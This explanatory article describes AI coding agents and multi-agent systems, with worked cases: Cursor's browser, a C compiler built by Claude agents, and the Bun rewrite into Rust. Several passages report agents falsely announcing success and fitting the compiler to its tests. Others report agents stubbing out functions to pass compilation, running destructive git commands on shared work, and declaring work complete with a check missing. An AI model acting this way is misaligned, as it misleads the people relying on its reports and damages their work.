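# AI agents in software and scientific research, and what their record shows about physical settings

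## What coding agents and research agents are, and how several are made to work together

A coding agent is a computer program that writes and changes other programs while a person supplies little more than the goal. It uses a large language model, a system that has learned from a huge amount of text to produce more text, including code. While a chatbot uses such a model to answer one message and then waits for the next, an agent runs the model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file, gets the result and chooses again, until it finishes the job or uses up its budget. A research agent runs the same loop to work towards a finding, such as a proof, a faster algorithm or an explanation of some data. Since 2025, companies and laboratories have used teams of these agents, sometimes hundreds at once, to work on commercial software and scientific problems.

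### One small fix, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more. A customer complains that the shop charged for delivery on an order of exactly £50. The agent starts with that complaint and a copy of the shop's code.

The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file itself. To search the code for the word "delivery", it writes a request, and the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, runs the search and returns the matching lines. The harness gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and limits. It can be very simple. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks how well models fix bugs on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and the harness it uses there is a loop in which the model takes one action at a time.

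One of the matching lines waives the charge when the total is greater than 50, but the rule should apply when the total is at least 50. The model sends the harness an edit that corrects the condition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried several ways of letting a 2024 model edit files. The most reliable was a tool that replaces an exact piece of old text with new text, and only if the old text occurs exactly once. Otherwise, the tool returns an error message and the model tries again.

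Next the agent runs the test suite, a collection of short programs that feed known inputs to parts of the software and compare the answers with the right ones, which programmers wrote down beforehand. One test fails. The shop also gives a discount on orders strictly over £50, and it turns out that both rules relied on the line the agent has just changed, so an order of exactly £50 now gets a discount it should not. Programmers call this a regression: a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. The failure message gives the name of the test, the right price and the price that the code produced. The agent reads it, restores the old line, writes a separate comparison for delivery and runs the suite again. Everything passes. (Everything had also passed before the agent touched the code, because nobody had written a test of the delivery charge on an order of exactly £50.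 A careful agent adds one.)

The complaint, the instructions, the search results and the failure message together make up the agent's context, the text available to the model at one moment. Context is limited in length, so on a long job the harness has to drop or summarise older material. The model can no longer use what was dropped unless someone saved it in a file.

The test suite was the verifier here, the means of checking whether work is correct. On other jobs the verifier may be a proof checker, an experiment, or a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language.

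All of this happened in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment from which the agent's commands cannot reach the live shop or its customers' records. The bad first edit damaged only a copy, and the harness could have deleted that copy and started again.

The fix gets from the sandbox into the shop through version control, also known as source control, a system that stores the shared code and a record of every past change to it. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, likens it to Google Drive for program code. People and agents each work on their own copy, then propose a change, usually as a "pull request". Reviewers may read the change, automatic tests run on it, and if all goes well the system merges it, which means adding it to the version that everybody shares. When two changes touch the same lines, somebody has to decide which one to keep. A team that regrets a merge can go back to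 the earlier code, but any customers the faulty version overcharged will still need refunds.

The SWE-bench benchmark tests agents on this routine. According to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, it gives the agent a real bug report and a copy of the project's code from just before a human fixed the bug, then grades the agent's work using the tests that came with the human's fix. The "Verified" version has 500 such fixes from twelve popular Python projects. Models went from low single digits to near-perfect scores in two years, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

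A verifier of this kind can reject good code or accept bad code. Epoch AI instructs models not to modify the tests, because a sound solution that also renamed a function would fail the original ones. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, was concerned about the opposite error. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but could not be used as it stood, because of thin test coverage, poor formatting or poor general quality. Models have improved a good deal since then, but test suites still miss problems that nobody thought to test for.

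Research agents need a verifier too. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Every attempt at this task can be judged by timing the code and running the checks, but much of science has no comparable test.

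### Why use several agents, and what it costs

A multi-agent system is two or more agents, each with its own context, working towards one goal. One reason to use several agents is that each agent's context is limited. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes an agent that reads a customer's whole order history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the main agent needs. Anthropic recommends the split when a subtask generates more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main job. Another reason is speed, since ten agents can search ten places at once. A separate agent can also give a second opinion on code, because it starts from the code without the writing model's reasoning and mistaken assumptions in its context.

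Agents also cost more to run than chats because they use more tokens. A single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, according to 2025 figures from Anthropic cited in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs*.

The other drawbacks are harder to measure. A 100-token summary leaves things out, and the agent that receives it can't tell what is missing. If the summary is wrong, every agent that relies on it builds on the mistake, a process known as error amplification. Separate copies of the work also become incompatible. Suppose one agent renames a function in the shop's code while another, on its own copy, writes a new page that uses the old name. Both copies pass their tests, and they merge without a conflict because the changes are on different lines, but the merged code breaks the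 shop. This is roughly why ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, an account of a system from 2025, rated such teams as strong on research that divides into parallel strands and weaker on tightly interdependent work such as coding. Companies have since used them for coding on a very large scale.

### The basic arrangements

Most teams of agents follow one of five patterns, or some mixture of them.

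- Independent agents attempt the same task without seeing each other's work, and the harness pools the results, by majority vote or by asking a further model to choose. One agent's mistake cannot infect the others, though they may all share a blind spot. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes a system in which one company's model wrote the candidate fixes and another's picked among them. Augment, which sells coding tools, took the idea no further because of the extra cost.

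- Equals share a task list. Each agent takes an open task, marks it as taken, merges the result and comes back for another. Nobody is in charge, so version control has to carry most of the coordination.

- An orchestrator, which may be an agent or a fixed script, divides the work and hands the pieces to workers, each of which carries out one assignment and reports back. In Anthropic's research system a lead agent analyses the question and starts several subagents that search in parallel. The planners and workers with which the software company Cursor built a web browser belong here as well.

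- An implementer writes and reviewers criticise. An adversarial reviewer has a separate context and instructions to find faults. At Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and when Anthropic ran it over old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is a useful fraction, and it leaves two thirds.

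- Rival proposals compete in a tournament. Agents draft competing answers, a judge (often another model) compares them, and the winners go on to further rounds of revision and comparison. The pattern suits questions for which no test suite exists, but the result can be no better than the judge.

Which of these works best depends a great deal on the task, as controlled comparisons have found.

### Thirty thousand changes a day

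*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026. By September it was merging over 30,000 a day, or about one every three seconds.

Willison (2026), a programmer commenting on Anthropic's post, describes the daily chart as starting the year at around 1,000 merges on weekdays and peaking at 30,401 on 9 September. The company's figure for September therefore seems to reflect its busiest days rather than the monthly average. Merges fall at weekends, and they dropped below 1,000 a day in one "quiet week" at the end of July. Agents can run at weekends, so the dips suggest that people still start or approve much of the work.

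Anthropic's code outgrew Git, the standard version control system, in which every copy carries the full history and works without a network connection. The history of the main branch had reached almost 100 gigabytes, and automatic tests needed about 25 million fresh copies of the code a day. Done naively, this would have meant moving over 600 petabytes daily. At the peak, the company ran several hundred internal mirrors of the code to keep up. Seven people, with Claude, then built a replacement named Scion and a new code review tool, and moved the whole company over in five months. Scion does its work on central servers and, as InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) notes, gives up offline use. It needs about one two-hundredth of the processing power and memory that the mirrors did. Newman compares this with a similar project at Google that took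 a larger team over four years, but grants that Google's problem was harder.

Scion is less impressive on a closer look. Companies outgrew public version control long before agents arrived. Meta (2022) traces its own system back ten years, to a time when only people were writing the code. A former member of Meta's source control team, sunshowers (2026), charged in *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke* that Scion's way of recording changes was a deliberate copy of Mononoke, the server behind Meta's system, and that Anthropic had failed to credit it. typesanitizer, who works on source control at the data company Databricks, also judged that part copied in *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*. Anthropic updated its post on 15 October with more detail on the earlier projects. Rebuilding a design that has survived most of a decade in heavy use is easier than finding one,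 because others have already made the mistakes and corrected them. sunshowers still called the five-month rebuild "quite an achievement", which seems fair. Skilled engineers also had to steer the work. Anthropic made heavy use of adversarial review and found it very effective but also "myopic". Left alone, Claude over-engineered parts of the system to meet hypothetical concerns.

A merge count doesn't show how significant each change was or whether anyone read it. A single merge may be a new product or a corrected comma, and an agent that introduces a fault and later repairs it adds two to the total. At Salesforce, AI tools raised the volume of code by about 30%, but the time reviewers spent on the largest changes levelled off or even fell. The company concluded that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with those changes.

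More output does not necessarily mean more progress either. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, assuming the new code is as good as the old, and noted that some colleagues disagreed. Counts of merged code also leave out discarded work. Rickard, in *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour*, expects the best teams to throw away far more code than they merge. He cites Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2, which generated 77 million candidate programs for 770 competition entries, or 100,000 per entry. This was affordable because each failed program cost almost nothing.

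### From one setting to another

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Epoch AI has a similar doubt about the bug-fixing exam, which consists mainly of simple faults in well-known public projects. Models may have seen some of the answers in training, and a high score may be a weaker guide to how they would perform on a company's private code.

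Both of those steps stay inside a computer. In the invented shop, the tests exposed the agent's mistake within seconds, and the mistake ruined only a disposable copy. An agent that directs a chemistry robot may wait days to learn that it was wrong, and version control cannot restore a spent sample. Cases will differ in how the agents learned they were wrong and in what was lost when an attempt failed. The record's value as evidence about other settings depends on those differences.

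## A browser and a compiler built from scratch by teams of agents

In two experiments in early 2026, teams of agents were set to write large programs with very little human help. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, assigned its agents a web browser, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, assigned his a compiler for C, the language most of the Linux operating system is written in. Engineers have built browsers and compilers for decades, so the agents had published standards to follow, and their models' training data included many earlier attempts.

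### Cursor's browser

A browser turns the code of a web page into the page a person sees. It reads the text and structure (HTML), applies the rules for appearance (CSS), works out where everything goes and draws it. It also runs the small JavaScript programs that make a page respond to clicks. Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, started building a browser in November 2025 as a side project to see what the newest models could do. A browser suited the purpose because public standards describe its behaviour in detail and anyone can judge its progress by looking at the screen.

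A single agent did badly at first. Lin recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases* that it lost track of what it was doing and kept stopping to announce success when it was nowhere near finished. With newer OpenAI models, a single agent built a simple browser without JavaScript, but it would have taken far too long to build a complete one.

The agents in the first team had equal status. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a shared file in which each agent looked up what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task at the same moment, the file had a lock that only one agent could hold at a time, while the others waited.

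Agents held the file lock too long, failed to release it, or crashed while holding it. Some tried to take a lock they already had, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents produced only as much as two or three would, because they spent most of their time waiting. More careful instructions didn't help.

Cursor then replaced the lock with a check at the moment of writing, a method called optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but its change went through only if no other agent had altered the file since. This was simpler and sturdier, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts of the browser. No agent was responsible for the whole project, and big tasks were the most likely to collide with other agents' work. The team worked for long periods without making progress.

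Cursor organized the agents in a hierarchy, according to the January announcement. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers carried out one task each, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin wrote in a fuller account in February that this arrangement took several attempts to get right. In one version, all the planning came first, and the whole team had to wait for its slowest worker. In the next, a single lead agent planned, supervised, reviewed and merged. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too early. Lin concluded that it had too many duties.

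In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the entire goal and writes no code. It can hand an area such as CSS to a sub-planner, which can divide that area further. Each worker has its own copy of the code. When it finishes, it sends the planner a note of what it did, what it found and where it departed from the plan. This design no longer has a judge, because the agents had become reasonably good at following instructions through to the end.

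Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked all finished work and resolved conflicts before anything merged. With hundreds of workers waiting on one integrator, a queue formed. The workers could already resolve conflicts themselves, so Cursor dropped the role. Such a check is more practical for slower teams. *TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate verification manager demands evidence, such as test output, and can reject finished work. After each rejection, the team gets half as many cycles to fix the problems. Workers in that system run one after another because its designers did not care much about speed.

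To keep the agents working quickly, Cursor dropped the rule that every change must leave the browser in working order. Under that rule, a single typo could halt everyone, because agents left their own tasks to fix the same error and overwrote one another's repairs. Without the rule, agents kept working and left small errors for others to fix, usually within a few changes. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady, and suggests doing a final clean-up on a separate copy before any release.

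The system ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code for the browser, FastRender. At its peak, the system had about 2,000 agents, roughly 300 to a machine, Lin said in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). Nobody could steer a run once it had started. The agents could find their mistakes in three main ways: by consulting the web standards, which Cursor had put in the project's folders; by compiling their code with Rust's unusually strict compiler; and by comparing screenshots of their pages with a correct image.

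### What happened when other people tried it

Cursor published the code on 14 January with a video of the browser running, but without build instructions. Two days later, a pseudonymous programmer reported in the post *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The programmer checked the last 100 changes, found none that compiled cleanly, and noted that recent changes had been merged despite failing checks.

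Cursor's decision to tolerate errors partly explains this. One error is enough to stop a program compiling, so a team with a low but steady error rate may have a broken program most of the time. At its peak rate of about 1,000 changes an hour, the team made 100 changes in about six minutes, so the search couldn't confirm embedding-shapes's suspicion that the browser had never compiled. But the complaint was fair, because Cursor had announced a browser without pointing to any version that worked.

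Lin, posting as wilsonzlin on the forum Hacker News, replied that the build had been fixed in a newer version. He wrote that the harness sometimes left the code incomplete for a while, but that the code did converge. The browser was a test case for research on the harness, and Cursor had no current plans to make it a product.

Willison (2026) followed the new instructions and got the repaired browser running, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a comment on Cursor's post of the same name. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. Willison's own site was legible, but a quotation mark that should have appeared once was repeated. He was impressed, and took the glitches as evidence that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser. In the later interview, Lin loaded pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN,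 which were slow but usable. JavaScript was off because one of the agents had disabled it while others were still working on it.

The claim that the browser was built "from scratch" was harder to defend, because it used parts of Servo, an existing open-source browser engine, and Taffy, a library that computes two of the main kinds of page layout. One agent had also added a ready-made JavaScript engine instead of waiting for other agents to finish the browser's own. Lin agreed that the agents should have written some of these parts themselves, and began to remove them. He rejected the charge that they had only combined other people's code, since they were writing their own JavaScript engine, text handling and several kinds of layout. He had not specified in his instructions which outside code they could use.

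The browser's code was poor. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) scored it 2.1 out of 5 for architecture and 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, the latter among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. The company, which sells the tool that produced these scores, estimates that a change to the browser would take about four times as long as the same change to a well-built system.

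Gregory Terzian, who works on Servo and posts on Hacker News as polyglotfacto, made a more specific criticism. The web standard requires a browser to clear a queue of small waiting jobs after each task, and redrawing the screen counts as a task. The agents' code treated redrawing as an exception, and its comments cited the standard as the reason. The agents misread the standard even though they had a copy in the project's folders. The mistake concerns the order of events, so a screenshot of a still page would not have exposed it.

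Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works". An engineer at the company told Goldman that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, 2026).

Meanwhile embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity, had built a rival browser. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that one person and one agent built it in three days, with 20,000 lines of code and no outside Rust packages. By Willison's count, Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines. This isn't a fair comparison between one agent and many, because the small browser attempted less and a person steered its agent throughout. Still, most of Cursor's code was evidently not needed to display a legible page.

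### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Carlini on 5 February 2026, describes a far smaller team of 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access. They had to write a C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same task. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but its compiler could not handle any large real program.

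There was no orchestrator, and the agents had no channel for messages. A short script started a new session whenever the last one ended. (One agent accidentally issued a command that killed its own script, and so put itself out of work.) Each session followed the same routine:

1. The agent starts in a fresh container, a type of sandbox, with a new copy of the code and the progress notes that earlier sessions left behind.
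2. It picks a task and claims it by adding a text file with a name such as "parse_if_statement.txt" to a folder of current tasks. The file is the lock.
3. If another agent has already claimed that task, Git blocks the second claim and the agent picks something else.
4. The agent does the work, merges in the other agents' changes, sends its own to the shared copy and removes the lock.

Changes often conflicted, and the agents resolved the conflicts. A few agents had standing roles. One merged duplicate code, another criticised the design as an experienced Rust programmer would, and another kept the documentation up to date.

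Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He argues that an agent will work on whatever problem the tests pose, so a faulty test leads it to solve the wrong one. He kept the printed results to a few lines to save context. Because the model can't track time and would spend hours running tests, he added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether its latest change had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

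Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini introduced stricter automatic checks on every change. Cursor made the opposite choice. Waiting for a check holds up much less work with 16 agents than with hundreds.

### How the team got stuck on Linux

While hundreds of tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could take a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, to compile. When they moved on to the kernel, 16 agents did no better than one.

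The kernel consists of thousands of files, but they compile into a single program that either starts or doesn't. Every agent that tried to build it hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' fixes. The locks didn't help because there was only one task to claim.

Carlini's way out was GCC, the standard free C compiler, which has been in development since 1987 and was known to compile the kernel correctly. Compilers for the same type of processor follow shared conventions, so one program can mix files from two of them. He wrote a new test harness that made use of this:

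1. Pick some of the kernel's files at random for Claude's compiler, and compile all the others, the great majority, with GCC.
2. Join the results into a kernel and try to run it.
3. If it works, the bug is not in the files that Claude's compiler handled. Pick a different selection.
4. If it fails, the bug must be in those files, because GCC's are known to be good. Recompile some of them with GCC and try again, to narrow down the suspects.

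If an agent starts with 256 suspect files, one of which is bad, and halves the number with each build, it finds the bad file after eight builds. Since each agent had a different random selection, the agents now ran into different bugs in different files and could fix them at the same time. This method still missed some faults, where two files each worked alongside files compiled by GCC but failed together. Finding those pairs required delta debugging, which shrinks a failing combination step by step until only the parts that cause the failure remain.

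The team used GCC as a reference system, one known to work, against which it could compare its own compiler. The method also depends on being able to swap small parts between the two systems, and on failed attempts having minor consequences. A kernel that won't start uses up some computing time, and the next attempt begins from a clean copy. Few projects have a reference as good as GCC, though in a rewrite, such as the later port of the programming tool Bun, the old version can serve as the reference.

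### What the compiler could and couldn't do

The team wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. It could also compile the video game Doom, a traditional test for such projects.

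Carlini describes several limits of the compiler. Ordinary PC processors start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. Claude's compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that part. The agents had also begun an assembler and a linker, the programs that turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces together, but these were still buggy, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's. The compiler failed on some projects, and the programs it did compile ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. The compiler's own Rust code was reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but did not fully succeed, because new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked.

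Within hours, users also found that the example in the project's own instructions, a program that prints "Hello world", failed on fresh copies of two popular versions of Linux because the compiler looked for some standard files in the wrong place. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test, describes this failure and reports another. Claude's compiler got through all 2,844 C files of the tester's kernel without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. The test seems to have used Claude's own assembler for those files, which may be why Carlini's kernel worked and this one did not.

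The same test compiled SQLite with both compilers. Claude's version answered every query correctly, but took two hours and six minutes to run a set of queries that GCC's unoptimised version finished in ten seconds. Nearly all of the difference came from one query, which took 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047, about 158,000 times as long. The tester blames poor use of registers, the processor's few fastest storage slots, which made each step about four times slower, and says that the effect compounded over a billion steps. That can't be right, because if each step takes four times as long, the whole query also takes four times as long, however many steps it has. GCC's version also couldn't have run a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, so it must have used a much shorter search. It is more likely that an error in Claude's compiler made SQLite use a longer search that reached the same answer, which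 a test that checks only answers would miss.

Lattner (2026) reviews the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. Chris Lattner created LLVM, the compiler project that Apple's Swift and many other languages rely on. He found a competent textbook design, about what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and called that a milestone. He also found that several design choices were aimed at passing the tests, where a human engineer would have built something more general. He doubted that the compiler would handle code outside its test suite well, and thought its reported bugs supported this. The "Hello world" failure is consistent with his view. Carlini had put most of his effort into the tests and added new ones whenever he saw the agents go wrong, but the compiler was still partly fitted to those tests.

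Lattner saw nothing new in the compiler's design. Carlini calls the project a "clean-room" implementation because the agents had no internet access, but LLVM and GCC were clearly in the model's training data. Lattner thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He doesn't object to that, having learned from GCC himself. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rebuilding a well-documented kind of program than about designing an unfamiliar one.

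### Why locks failed for Cursor and were enough for Carlini

Cursor's locks failed because of their design, not the size of the team, which had 20 agents to Carlini's 16. Cursor had one lock on one file, and every agent needed it to claim a task or report progress, so an agent that forgot to release it held up the whole team. Carlini had a separate lock for each task, so an agent that forgot to release one would have blocked only that task.

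Carlini's scheme also gave agents fewer ways to make mistakes. Cursor's agents could change the shared file without taking the lock, so the locking scheme worked only if they all took it. In Carlini's scheme, Git rejects a change from an agent whose copy is out of date. The agent has to fetch the latest version first, which contains the other agent's claim. Cursor's second scheme used a similar write check, and it also worked better than locking.

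Cursor's agents avoided hard tasks under the write check, but Carlini reports no such trouble. His agents mostly took what he calls the "next most obvious" problem, which doesn't sound much more ambitious. The difference was that failing tests had already divided the compiler into small problems, so an agent that solved an easy one still helped finish the compiler. Cursor's early instructions to implement the web standards were so vague that its agents worked in depth on features hardly anyone uses. Somebody had to decide what mattered, and Cursor eventually gave that job to planners. Carlini's agents also got stuck when they reached the kernel and ran out of separate problems to solve. He got them moving again by finding a new way to divide the work, without appointing a manager.

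This is an explanation after the fact. The two teams used different models on different programs, and neither tried the other's arrangement. The controlled comparisons discussed later are a better guide to when central coordination helps.

Cursor did run one comparison between its old system and a new one that kept the models the same. Lin (2026) reports it in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published in July, and concedes that the browser "fell far short of polished software". Both systems had to rebuild SQLite in Rust from 835 pages of documentation. Cursor graded them with a test suite that the agents didn't know existed, then checked the code for shortcuts, which guards against the fault that Lattner found in the compiler.

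Dividing agents into planners and workers had not solved the old system's coordination problems. Two planners would sometimes build the same thing in different ways without knowing it. In the new system, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, agents recorded their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depended on a decision had to link to it. Cursor also replaced Git with its own version control system.

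With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 changes in its first two hours, about 70 times the new one's pace. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and Cursor stopped it. One file, edited by 1,173 agents, accounted for 7,771 of them. In four hours, the new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts and passed 80% of the hidden tests. It later passed them all. In another pairing, with Claude Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, both systems eventually passed every test. The old system's database engine had 64,305 lines of code, and the new system's had 9,908.

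## Two rewrites of working software: Bun and Anthropic's Messages API

Companies sometimes rewrite a working program in another programming language to make it faster or to stop it crashing. The old version then serves as the reference system, as GCC did for Carlini's C compiler, so anyone unsure what the new version should do can run the old one. In 2026, agents rewrote two programs that Anthropic depends on: Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, and the Messages API, through which customers' software reaches Claude. A first draft took a few days for Bun and about a week for the core of the API. Bun passed all its tests roughly a week later, but the API needed months of checking. Much of the difference came from Bun's large existing test suite, which worked on either version.

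### Why Bun changed languages

Bun runs JavaScript outside the web browser, on servers and programmers' computers. It also installs packages, runs tests and prepares code for release, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) says he wrote the first version in a year, in the language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and runs its coding tool, Claude Code, on it, so Sumner's account of the port to Rust also describes his employer's model.

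A program has to reserve memory for its data and later release it exactly once. In Zig, the programmer writes an instruction to release the memory at each place where the program might finish with it. If the programmer forgets one, the program gradually uses up the computer's memory, which is called a leak. If the program releases the same memory twice, or uses it after releasing it, it may crash. Managing memory was unusually hard in Bun because JavaScript releases memory automatically, and Bun had to coordinate that with its own manual releases. The team already ran several kinds of automatic memory check, but Sumner was still "tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes".

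Rust releases memory automatically when a program has finished with it, and its compiler rejects most code that would use the memory afterwards. Mistakes that used to reach users as crashes become error messages before the program runs, and agents can work through thousands of these messages without a break.

Some defenders of Zig argued that the language was not at fault, because a well-designed Zig program can reserve memory in large groups and release each group at once. Sumner answered that Bun had tried this almost everywhere for a while, but that it became difficult wherever JavaScript's garbage collector managed some of the data. He doesn't blame Zig either, and says other projects written in it don't have Bun's bugs.

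Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port it by hand, with no fixes or new features in the meantime. Gergely Orosz points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the old program usually keeps gaining features during a rewrite, which then have to be rewritten too, so a nine-month project can take more than two years. Sumner had settled for stricter style rules in Zig, but then decided to spend a week testing whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could do the port.

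### A rulebook and a trial on three files

Sumner decided to port everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. He also decided that the Rust should follow the Zig almost line by line, even where a Rust programmer would have written something neater, and that tidying could come later. The close match made the result easier to check, since a reviewer could compare any piece of it with the original.

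He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in Bun's Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the answers as a rulebook. The rulebook was about 600 lines long, according to Orosz. One rule banned several popular Rust libraries, because Bun handles files and network connections itself. Another let agents rearrange code so that Rust's compiler would accept it, as long as they left a note saying so.

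Rust's compiler requires information about how long each piece of data must stay in memory, which the rulebook could not provide. Zig's compiler doesn't require it, so the old code left much of it implicit. Sumner had agents go through every field of every data structure, trace how the program used it and propose an answer. Two adversarial reviewers then challenged each proposal, and the results went into a table for the other agents to consult. Another round of review checked the table and the rulebook for contradictions, and Sumner read both himself.

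He tried the rules on three of the 1,448 files before having agents port the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two adversarial reviewers compared it with the Zig and the rules, and a fourth agent made the corrections. In the account given by Anthropic's guide to code migrations (2026), one agent translated three files using the rules, another translated three "like a senior Rust engineer", and a third drew new rules from the differences. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the port. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same trial.

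The guide recommends throwing the trial files away, since their purpose is to improve the rules. It takes the same approach to the full port. When reviewers keep finding the same mistake in many files, someone adds a sentence to the rulebook and the agents redo those files. This is a sensible defence against error amplification, because a bad rule can put the same fault into a thousand files and correcting the rule can remove it from all of them.

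### Sixty-four agents in four folders

About two minutes after the agents started on the full set of files, they began to interfere with one another's work because they were sharing one folder. One agent ran "git stash", a Git command that sets aside uncommitted changes (those not yet saved to the project's history). A programmer working alone can do this safely, but in a shared folder the command can also set aside other agents' unfinished work. Another agent ran the command that restores these changes. Then an agent ran "git reset --hard", which discards uncommitted changes.

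The usual remedy is to give each agent its own working copy, as Cursor and Carlini did. Bun's repository was so big that separate copies would have filled the disk, and the agents' changes had to compile together eventually anyway. Sumner instead told Claude to instruct the agents never to run "git stash", "git reset" or any other Git command that doesn't commit a specific file immediately. The instructions also banned all slow commands, including Cargo, Rust's build tool.

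The port then ran properly but too slowly, so Sumner spread it over four working copies, each with 16 agents. At Cursor, more careful instructions had failed to stop agents from misusing a lock. The rule for Bun probably worked better because it required less of the agents, who only had to avoid a few commands and commit their own files one at a time.

At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The translation took about two days, according to Orosz. Two adversarial reviewers read every line before an agent committed it. Sumner compares this to the human practice of having someone other than the author review a change, because the author wants it merged.

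Following the Zig code so closely probably helped these reviewers. *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a study from the small software lab assay, took real reorganised code, removed one check that the old version made, and asked agents to verify the result. When the code had only moved to new files, so that old and new lined up, the agents restored the missing check in all 36 sessions. On a rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in 8 of 74 sessions and often declared the work complete without it. Length may explain part of the gap, but on another rewrite, in which each old check had become one matching rule, they succeeded in all 11 sessions. The study did not isolate the cause, but it suggests that two reviewers per change would be much less useful on a port that redesigned the program.

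### From 16,000 errors to a full pass

None of the new code worked yet. The Zig version compiled as a single unit, but Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 crates, Rust's units of compilation, to make it build faster. Crates can't have circular dependencies, and Bun's code had many. After the agents resolved them, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

That comes to 250 errors for each of the 64 agents, which could divide the list as they had divided the files. For each crate, the harness ran the compiler once, saved the errors and grouped them by file. Agents fixed the errors without running the compiler again, two reviewers checked the changes, and another agent applied the corrections. Orosz reports that this stage took about 12 hours, most of them while Sumner's team was asleep.

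Told to get every crate to compile, some agents replaced functions that caused errors with stubs, which are empty functions that don't do the original's job. The compiler could not have caught the stubs, because an empty function breaks none of Rust's rules. The agents also began to write long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers that if a workaround needs a paragraph to justify it, the code is wrong and the agent must fix it. The stubs and long comments stopped within a few hours.

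Around this time, people found the unfinished code online and started arguing about it. The program couldn't yet print its own version number, and Sumner told them there was a very high chance he would throw all the code away.

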